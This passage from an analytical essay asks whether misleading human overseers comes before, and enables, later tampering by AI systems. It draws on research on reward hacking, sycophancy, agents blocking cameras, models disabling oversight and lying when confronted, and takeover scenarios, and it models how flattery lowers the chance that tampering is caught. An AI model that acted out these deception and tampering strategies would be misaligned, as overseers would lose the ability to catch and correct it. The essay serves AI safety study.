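# Whether corrupting human oversight comes first and enables later tampering by AI

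## How overseers correct an AI and how that can fail

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does, judging it, and changing or stopping the system when it does something wrong. Developers rely on oversight because they can't specify in advance everything they want from a system that answers open-ended questions or operates a computer, so some faults only show up once the system is running. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework both treat human oversight as a primary safety mechanism for high-stakes uses. Oversight can fail because the AI misleads the people who judge it, or because it interferes with the instruments, records or resources they depend on. One argument in AI safety research is that misleading the overseers tends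 to come first and lets the interference go unnoticed.

### One round of correction

The overseer is a person, group, or other AI that judges a system's behaviour and can correct it. When the system acts, some evidence of what it did reaches the overseer, such as the output itself, a log, or a complaint. The overseer decides whether the behaviour is acceptable, and that decision changes the system through retraining, a shutdown, or a rating that feeds into training. The path from noticing a fault to fixing it is called the correction channel.

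OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one such round. The company had prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra training signal. Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked flattery. It relied on the favourable evaluations and user trial, and rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that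 night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI trained the model partly on user approval, which it thinks helped push the model towards flattery, and then took user approval as evidence that the update was fine. No evaluation tested for flattery, so the testers' unease was the only warning left, and OpenAI overrode it. OpenAI still corrected the fault within a week, probably because the flattery was obvious once millions of people used the model and because an older version was ready to restore.

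### How judgements become training

OpenAI's account also describes the basic mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from what people rate highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the usual recipe. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will prefer. They then train the language model to maximize

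$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r_\phi$ the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting too far from a reference version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the language model. Other recipes replace the human raters with an AI judge, or with an automatic check such as a software test.

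Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers actually want but cannot measure, as reported crime stands in for crime. Reward hacking exploits the gap between the two. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The condition "if they understood it" matters because a strategy can baffle its overseers and still be excellent. The paper's example is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. In Go the reward is exactly right, since winning is the goal, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Where the reward is only a proxy, an overseer who does not understand a strategy cannot tell from the score whether it is brilliant or merely exploits the proxy.

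Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear even when it is less accurate, is a familiar reward hack in RLHF. Raters tend to prefer answers that affirm their own views, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and training makes the AI produce more of them. Wang and colleagues review a test of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed.

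Sycophancy can also spoil an attempt at correction. Suppose an operator challenges an answer that was right. A model whose training has associated challenges with mistakes may give way, and to the operator this would look like a successful correction. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* warns that a check meant to catch errors could amplify deference instead.

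Developers currently deal with most reward hacking by what Farquhar and colleagues call patching. They notice the bad behaviour and change the reward so that the behaviour no longer earns it. Patching needs an overseer who can notice the behaviour, which is harder with a multi-step reward hack. In such a hack, an early action is useless alone but lets a later one earn reward. The early action may look harmless, and it may also be what makes later evaluations unreliable.

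### Scoring by results and scoring by approval

An outcome-based objective scores an action by its measured results, such as profit earned or tests passed. An approval-based objective scores it by what the overseer thinks of the action, including the overseer's forecast of where it will lead, without waiting to see. Farquhar and colleagues write the difference as follows. In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximizes

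$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$. Their approval-based method, MONA, favours the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing that happens after the step enters the second expression.

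A toy experiment in the same paper shows how scoring an agent on results can lead it to disable monitoring. The agent moves around a grid with two blocks and a hole. It earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want only one block in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a block goes in. An agent that optimized the long-run total learned to block the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera earned no points itself, so this was a multi-step reward hack. An agent that optimized one step at a time, with approval derived from the intended behaviour, did not learn to do this.

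An outcome-based objective gives an AI an incentive to tamper with the measurement of outcomes and whatever feeds into it. An approval-based objective reduces that incentive but leaves the judge open to manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, and that their method cannot cure sycophancy. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain that this vulnerability is hard to remove because people must observe behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour always has a chance to influence the evaluation, even in a single exchange.

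The protection also depends on where the approval comes from, because approval based on outcomes again rewards the model for influencing them. In another of the MONA experiments, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then made from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. When they scored each rewrite by having a fixed copy of a model make the decision and checking the result, the hack returned, and the trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary.

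Farquhar and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's advice before they rate it. This should help overseers who are easily flattered, but it ties the rating to outcomes again, which MONA is designed to avoid. However, an overseer who never looks at outcomes loses one way of discovering that an earlier approval was a mistake.

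### Judge manipulation and world tampering

Judge manipulation means changing what overseers see or believe so that they approve what they would otherwise reject. World tampering means changing things outside the judge's mind, such as sensors, records, resources or institutions, in ways the overseers did not want. Suppose a bookkeeper prepares a firm's accounts and the owner signs them off each month. If the bookkeeper praises the owner's business sense and explains away a bad quarter to get a signature on accounts the owner would otherwise have sent back, that is judge manipulation. Moving the firm's money into a private account is world tampering. The theft may succeed because months of flattery have taught the owner not to read closely, but it may equally succeed because the owner was on holiday.

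People disagree about what counts as manipulation, even when humans do it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) study AI systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone, and find that the competing definitions depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so would raise the score that training optimizes. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. A system with an incentive might not act on it, because it may lack the data or the ability. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective; they make no claim about an inner life. Intent is hard to establish because researchers cannot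 inspect a language model's plans or world model. But without requiring intent, a single accidental lapse during training would count as manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of being influenced. Carroll and colleagues use it to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who are persuaded or coerced know about the influence, but only those who are persuaded assent to it. Covert influence can rely entirely on true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. Deception is therefore a special case of manipulation that aims to create a false belief.

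Harm is probably the most disputed of the four, because it needs a baseline. People change their minds without any AI, often for the better, and any account of how they would have changed otherwise involves political judgements. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it bypasses a person's reasoning, while harm in the outcome depends on whether it works and on what the person then does. In studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, they found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs or behaviour moved. Counting an AI's manipulative techniques is therefore a poor way to find out whether its overseer has been misled.

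The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that some features of manipulation can be present without others. The model had an incentive to be agreeable, since agreeable answers drew more approval, but OpenAI reported nothing that looks like planning. The users who liked the new version presumably did not realise that it had been trained in a way that pursued their approval. The harm to correction was that a faulty model passed its review. This fits judge manipulation, which does not require intent. It would not fit the stricter definition in *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations. That definition draws on Carroll and colleagues but requires the influence to be strategic as well as covert. The lack of intent does little to help an overseer trying to catch faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists manipulation among the things that could help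 an AI evade oversight if people were losing control of it.

### The falsified sensor

Now suppose the bookkeeper alters the ledger instead of flattering or stealing. This is world tampering, because the ledger is a record. It is also judge manipulation, because the ledger's only use is to make the owner believe something.

Officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an did much the same with air monitors, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). In February and early March 2016, four government employees tampered with monitoring equipment 28 times, stuffing cotton into the sampling devices to lower readings that could affect officials' performance appraisals. Ministry staff in Beijing noticed the abnormal figures. One site had recorded about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre while others in the same district recorded more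 than four times as much.

The standard version of this case in AI safety is a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond, and it picks whichever plan leads to camera footage that people judge to be good. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let it go but make the camera show a diamond anyway, and if a plan is complicated enough, the people watching can't tell which kind they have approved. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes the general form, in which a system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving them. The danger grows with the size of what is being measured. *REALab* (2020), a study of tampering in simulated environments, describes a hypothetical AI economist whose indicators look healthy while the real economy slumps.

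Researchers mostly sort such cases by what the system interferes with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates interference with the rule that computes the reward, including the human feedback that trains it, from interference with the information the rule receives, such as holding a picture in front of a camera. Wang and colleagues likewise separate manipulation of the judge from tampering with tests, logs and observation channels. These categories help organize defences, but they don't distinguish false readings that people have to believe from those that take effect without anyone believing them. In Xi'an, the false readings went to people, who had to believe them. In April 2026, French police were investigating whether someone had interfered with a temperature sensor at a Paris airport, after it recorded a spike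 that no other station in the area did, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A gambler had staked $119 on a warm day and made $21,398. If someone did tamper with the sensor, the reading only had to settle the bet, and no official had to believe it. The blocked camera in the grid experiment worked the same way.

In both cities, neighbouring instruments revealed the anomaly. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are worth having, but doubt that adding more would protect against a system that can plan around all of them.

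When an AI falsifies a sensor, the same act tampers with the world and gives overseers a false belief, so such cases cannot show which failure comes first. The disagreement is about cases in which the two happen separately. One view is that an AI that flatters or deceives its overseers weakens their ability to notice faults, so that later and larger tampering with the world goes unseen. The other is that manipulating judges and tampering with the world are separate failures, each of which can happen without the other and needs its own remedy.

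## The argument that corrupting the judge comes first

The view that misled overseers open the way to tampering starts from how engineers usually make things safe. They try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if this loop works on it, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ways the loop can fail. He thinks one of the most basic ways is that something goes wrong and nobody notices.

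### The premises

Pieced together from the writers who hold it, the argument has three premises:

1. People fix a fault in an AI only if someone notices it.
2. Whether anyone notices depends on what the overseers see and how they judge it.
3. Whatever degrades what overseers see, or how they judge it, hides every later fault and not just the present one.

If all three hold, an AI that manipulates its judges also helps hide whatever it does afterwards, including tampering that nobody has yet thought to look for.

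Wentworth illustrates the first two premises with a software executive who tries to prevent errors by paying developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard and docking their pay for changes that add any. The developers soon write software that fails without showing an error message. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before, and the product probably gets worse over time because the people who could fix problems learn about fewer of them. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. Raters mark down the faults they can see, so training removes some faults and makes the rest harder to see. In one real case, a neural network learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that a human observer would think the hand had grasped it.

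Raters can teach an AI to deceive without meaning to. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* (2022) that judges are often misinformed or confused, so they will sometimes penalize an AI for accurate information and reward behaviour that fools them into thinking things are going well. Using an AI as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes RLHF and related methods as shifting the target of optimization to the evaluator, whether human or machine, and adds that people may be unable to judge systems that know more than they do.

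The third premise turns a single mistake into a general problem. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this a recursive failure: the system makes errors and also weakens the means of detecting them. But the premise is too strong. A manager whom an AI has flattered about her prose may still notice that money is missing from the accounts. The premise holds only if the damage extends to many kinds of fault, for instance because the manager now trusts the AI in general or has stopped looking at the records herself. The flattering version of GPT-4o got past OpenAI's review, but people could still recognise the flattery once the model was in use.

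Wentworth considers the objection that organizations set up incentives like the executive's all the time, and humanity is still here. He replies that organizations do hide problems at every level, that the public often learns of them only after a disaster, and that we have survived these disasters because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out humanity. This reply is fair, but it implies that correction can still work after the damage has become obvious. The argument is therefore most worrying for faults whose first visible result is also irreversible.

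### Why passing a test may show little

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars. A manufacturer can crash a few test cars and get a fairly good idea of what would happen on the road, because a chassis crumples the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But suppose developers find that their AI sometimes fakes its results, and after they change the training, they notice fewer cases. The AI may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them. It may also have learned to predict when they would catch it, and to deceive them only when they wouldn't.

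Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and looked unusually clean while many of his rivals were disqualified for doping. Investigators later concluded that he had led an exceptionally sophisticated doping operation. Karnofsky allows that an AI that deceives people only when it expects to get away with it could still be useful if audits were frequent enough to leave it few chances.

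Even a test that no AI could cheat would not solve what Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's Lear gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have it. An AI might likewise behave well for as long as people can shut it down or modify it, and change when it gets a real chance to take control. Nobody can run a clean test of how it would behave in that second situation.

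Even people who are pessimistic about AI disagree about how much these problems undermine testing. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, describes a hypothetical AI of roughly human level that is trained to accept correction and very closely monitored. It reasons in readable language, specialists probe its internal workings, and its overseers set traps for it. The essay puts the chance of success at about 11% and argues that this is different from certain failure. It compares the overseers to a teacher who wants to know whether a student understands algebra. The student might be cheating or guessing from the teacher's face, but the teacher can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for written explanations. Each time the student succeeds, the teacher gains some evidence of understanding.

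Wentworth answers that this way of thinking rarely works in practice, because people who measure something easy in place of something hard tend to misunderstand how the two are related. They are about as likely to update in the wrong direction as the right one, so they would do better to ignore the measurement. For example, training an AI to search itself for bad intentions and report them can only select for reports that sound as though they came from such a search.

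Wentworth's scepticism, if correct, weakens the argument about corrupted judges. Corrupting a judge does the most harm when the judge was fairly good to begin with, and if overseers could never learn much from an AI's behaviour, manipulation would have little to spoil. The argument therefore fits better with the moderate view that careful testing gives real but fallible evidence.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay raised a related complaint, that RLHF fixes some faults and hides others, and Wentworth counts only the hiding. Wentworth answered that companies would train away the easily noticed faults anyway, for commercial reasons, so extra research on RLHF gains little. That may be a good reason for a researcher to work on something else, but it doesn't show that RLHF leaves overseers worse off overall. That depends on how many faults RLHF removes and how well it hides the rest.

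### Four different claims

People who say that corrupting the judge "comes first" may mean that manipulation happens earlier than tampering (order), that it makes undetected tampering more likely (enabling), that tampering would fail without it (necessity), or that a system that learns to manipulate its judges tends to learn tampering later (growth). Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

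Only the enabling claim follows from the three premises, and it also has the most support among these writers. Wentworth holds that RLHF makes it far more likely that a catastrophic error will arrive without warning signs, and Kasneci and Kasneci's recursive failure is an enabling claim too. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) tells it as a story. AI companies find their systems faking data and stealing money, and train them not to. The incidents become rare, but the AIs have mostly learned not to get caught. When a worried colleague objects to building a larger model, the other side of the debate shows a chart of plummeting incidents and extrapolates it to zero.

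The claim that corrupting the judge comes first also depends on an assumption about what an AI has access to. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) gives the clearest version of the argument. It imagines a company, Magma, that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks. In the laboratory, Alex has no direct access to the internet, and people assign its rewards. Alex gets the highest reward by doing its tasks well and appearing safe, while telling people what they want to hear and sometimes deceiving them about how well it did. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex, which transform science and technology faster than people can follow. Alex can now raise its reward by altering records, threatening people or editing the reward directly, and eventually by seizing control so that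 nobody can undo any of this.

Manipulation comes first in this story because people's opinions are the main thing Alex can influence in the laboratory. An AI with free access to a computer from the start might tamper first. Cotra describes the clean division between laboratory and deployment as a simplification, and expects real systems to do much of their learning while in use. There is also some evidence of the opposite order, in which a model tampers first and then deceives people to cover it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about what they had done when confronted.

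Hardly anyone asserts necessity outright. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a study of using lie detectors during training, comes closest, stating that many of the broader harms ascribed to advanced AI "depend on undetected deception". "Many" leaves room for exceptions, and Karnofsky's own story contains some. Late in it, an AI robs a bank after other AIs have disabled the bank's security system. People find out, and many around the world call for a halt to AI development. Others resist for fear of falling behind rival countries, and the systems improve faster than anyone can diagnose the last incident. On the first premise, overseers must notice a fault before they can correct it, but noticing isn't enough, since the overseers in this passage notice the fault and still can't fix it.

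Cotra and Karnofsky both claim that corrupting human oversight leads to later tampering, for somewhat different reasons. In Cotra's story, Alex does whatever raises its reward, first through people and later through records and machines. Cotra expects that penalizing Alex for an attempt to seize control would probably make it more patient. Karnofsky puts more weight on such penalties. In his account, an AI that loses reward whenever people discover a theft has a reason to consider whether they will ever discover the next one, so it plans further ahead and waits for a theft it can get away with permanently. As evidence that the progression is possible, Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which language models' behaviour ranged from sycophancy to active tampering with their own reward.

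The growth claim can be true even if manipulation doesn't cause tampering, because a system might learn both from the same lesson, that reward is what counts. Training it not to flatter would then leave the tampering in place. If the enabling claim is true, though, an honest system's tampering should at least be easier to catch.

### Twenty acts of tampering

A made-up example shows how large the enabling effect could be. Suppose an AI tampers with a firm's records twenty times, and the overseer catches each act with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. The chance that all twenty escape notice is

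$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

or 0.08%. Now suppose the AI has spent months winning the overseer's trust, so that the overseer catches each act with probability only 0.03. The chance that all twenty escape becomes

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

or 54%. By the second act, the alert overseer has probably caught something. The misled one doesn't reach even odds until the twenty-third.

A second check helps greatly if it is independent. Suppose an outside auditor who has never dealt with the AI also catches each act with probability 0.3. The chance that every act escapes both checks is then 0.54 × 0.0008, or about 0.04%, which is lower than with the alert overseer alone. But if the auditor only reads the misled overseer's summaries, the chance stays at 54%. How independent real checks are is a separate, empirical question.

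The arithmetic makes two assumptions that favour the argument. The first is that the overseer has an independent chance of catching each act. If all twenty acts use the same trick, and the overseer either can see through it or can't, then either all are caught or none are. All twenty then escape detection 70% of the time with an alert overseer and 97% of the time with a misled one. Manipulation still helps the AI, but the tampering would probably have succeeded without it. The second assumption is that catching one act is enough to put things right, which is false in Karnofsky's story of the bank.

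### Fooled once or lastingly damaged

So far the misled overseer has been misled throughout. An overseer can also be wrong about a single output and judge the next one as well as ever. If the overseer is misled for $k$ of the twenty acts and alert for the rest, the chance that all of them escape is $0.97^{k} \times 0.7^{20-k}$:

| Acts for which the overseer is misled | Chance that all twenty escape |
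|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 54% |

Fooling the overseer once barely helps the AI here, because the overseer still has nineteen good chances to catch it. Even if the AI deceives the overseer about half of the acts, it will almost certainly be caught. The argument that manipulation helps hide later tampering is therefore weak for isolated deceptions and much stronger for lasting damage to the overseer's judgment.

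A single deception can still be enough if it hides a decisive act, such as irreversibly handing over control of a system. It can also do lasting damage if it concerns the correction channel itself. In replies to comments on the 2022 essay, Wentworth warns against asking an AI which questions people should be asking about AI, since acting once on malicious advice could "permanently break the design loop". In the example of the firm, the AI might persuade the overseer to cancel the audit, and that one bad decision would lower the chance of catching each later act.

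Lasting damage can also build up without any single bad decision. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term calibration debt for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Each satisfactory answer makes people a little more willing to skip checking, and severe failures may be too rare to make them start checking again. People may first notice the gap in a high-stakes case.

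People who have lost the ability to judge may also struggle to notice the loss. Wentworth observes that someone who knows little about software can't easily tell good engineers from bad ones. They can consult an expert, but they then have to choose the expert, and they have no good way to find out if they chose badly. An overseer whose skill has faded has much the same problem when deciding whether to trust the AI or the colleague who doubts it.

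### Damage without deception

An AI can corrupt its judge without setting out to deceive anyone. The developers in Wentworth's story needn't consciously hide errors, because the pay scheme favours whoever's changes keep the dashboard clean. Training on approval can likewise favour behaviour that exploits what raters systematically overlook, even in a system with modest abilities. The robot hand fooled its human judges this way without intending to.

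Overseers can also miss a fault when nothing is manipulating them. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works and people share it widely, but only later does someone realise that it converts easily into a bomb. The model would have said so if anyone had asked. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy prepare gunpowder and has two AIs to advise him. One warns that the powder will explode, while the other describes the work as a ritual for seeing distant places. Even if the two debate in front of him, the lord lacks the background knowledge to tell which is right, so the honest adviser is of little use to him.

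Leaded petrol directly harmed the people who had to judge it. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harms appeared only after decades of large-scale use. As Wentworth notes, those harms included making people less intelligent and more aggressive. Leaded petrol therefore impaired some of the abilities people needed to recognise the problem.

Ordinary use of AI may have a milder effect of the same kind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them less prepared when they need to step in. People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, have to approve one action after another and gradually stop reading what they approve. They also do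 less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill to spot mistakes.

If developers then train the system on those approvals, Mitchell and colleagues think a feedback loop could develop. Tired overseers would approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training would produce more of them, and the overseers would check them even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow.

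If oversight decays in this way, the enabling claim gets stronger, because anything that impairs the judge makes later tampering easier to miss. But the claims about order and necessity get weaker, because an AI could tamper with its records unnoticed when its overseer was tired, without having flattered or deceived anyone first. Making the AI honest wouldn't restore the overseer's attention.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as enforced breaks and moving people between tasks, don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A firm that did this regularly could estimate the detection rate, which is a made-up number in the example above. It could then see if the rate was falling from 0.3 towards 0.03, at least for the kinds of error that someone had thought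 to plant.

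## Gradual loss of oversight through measured goals

Tired overseers who approve things without reading them can do a lot of damage inside one firm. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond thought experiment, imagined something similar happening to a whole society. In the first part of the essay, people lose control because AI becomes very good at improving the scores on whatever they can measure, including the measures they might have used to notice that something was wrong. This doesn't require an AI that plots a takeover.

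### Getting what people can measure

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behavior and use it to find what would win his vote. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because the answer depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants, and no quick experiment can settle that.

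Christiano thinks many goals split this way. For example, raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score best. People now shape the future partly by thinking and talking about what they want. Christiano expects this to matter less and less as systems that learn by trial and error get better at pursuing simple goals.

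People will try to harness these systems by giving them proxies for human goals. This will work for a while, but then pursuing the proxies will stop serving those goals. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and want to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers end up manipulating them into thinking they have had an impact. Police systems designed to reduce complaints and increase people's sense of security eventually do best by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislation designed to appear to solve problems eventually succeeds by making it harder for people to perceive them.

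Something like the police case has already happened without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures come from a podcast and are rough, but even a 40% fall is a large improvement, so the proxy seems to have exaggerated a real success, at least at first.

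Christiano's cases include both manipulating judges and tampering with the world. Advisers manipulate what investors believe, while a police force that suppresses complaints tampers with records and a company that captures its regulator tampers with an institution. In the essay, both kinds of behavior come from the same pressure to score well, and the manipulation doesn't have to happen first. The legislation case comes closest to the argument that corrupting the judge enables later tampering.

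For a while people can repair the damage by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. As the world becomes more complicated, these repairs become too hard for people to do unaided, so they hand them to AI as well and need some way to measure how well the AI is doing. Suppose a city discovers that its police have been suppressing complaints, and replaces the complaint count with an anonymous survey. When the survey goes wrong too, the city asks an AI to design a better measure and judges the designs by how much residents say they trust them. Residents' stated trust is now a proxy for the quality of the design, and misleading residents may be the easiest way to raise it.

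Christiano thinks millions of systems pursuing simple goals will eventually, in effect, oppose any large attempt at reform. A country that slows down anyway will fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really will be getting richer for a while. The essay's second part describes a scenario with systems that seek influence, which ends more suddenly.

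### When maximizing a proxy does harm

According to Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected to Christiano's story on the grounds that people have long used proxies without disaster. He argued that societies seem to have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, while life has kept getting better. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain when pursuing a proxy becomes harmful.

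A state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$. The person can't write down everything that matters, so they give an AI a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes. The AI then changes the world step by step to make $\tilde U$ as high as possible.

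Their example is a system that recommends content on a social platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. To put numbers on this, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

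| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's changes settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the AI could still raise the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

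Reaching the floor isn't necessarily a catastrophe. To show that it can be arbitrarily bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions. First, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\}$$

must be compact for every level of utility $u$. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, you can name any level of utility, however low, and there is some floor at which maximizing the proxy will eventually drag utility down to that level or below it.

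In *Against Proxy Optimization*, philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it only concerns what would happen if the floor were low, and the real floor might not be. Suppose people care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, utility is $x+y$, neither can fall below zero, and resources require that $2^x+2^y\le 20$. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends up at about $x=4.25$ and $y=0$. If the world started at $(3,3)$, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. But if it started at $(2,2)$, where utility was 4, people end up slightly better off, even though compactness holds in both cases.

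This condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can surely do harm even with such a limit. Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmeasured attribute is above its floor now and that every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present. If this is true, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, the condition holds for a world that starts at $(3,3)$ but fails for one that starts at $(2,2)$.

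I think it's easier to believe Actual Balance than compactness, since it only requires that people can rank states as better or worse.

The result concerns only the long run and gives no date for the decline. It is compatible with Garfinkel's observation because a proxy can do good for a long time before it does harm, especially if people keep replacing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study replacement too. At regular intervals, the human in their model looks at the world and either updates the proxy, keeps it or switches the AI off. The best attributes to measure are those with the highest sensitivity,

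$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

which is roughly how much utility the person gains per unit of resources spent on attribute $i$. At the start of the recommender example, this is about 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right pair. At the best balance it is 0.1 for all four, and the designers should stop.

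This method guarantees improvement only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to adjust the proxy. If the AI may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Neth objects that people who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity wouldn't need a proxy. A more modest strategy is to stop whenever things start getting worse, but that is hard to detect when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

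The model also leaves out corrupted oversight. Its human always sees the true state of the world, and the AI can't change what the human sees. The mathematics therefore supports Christiano's claim that fixed proxies can fail. It also shows how repairs can work while people see the world accurately, but not that those repairs will eventually fail too.

### More cameras, less understanding

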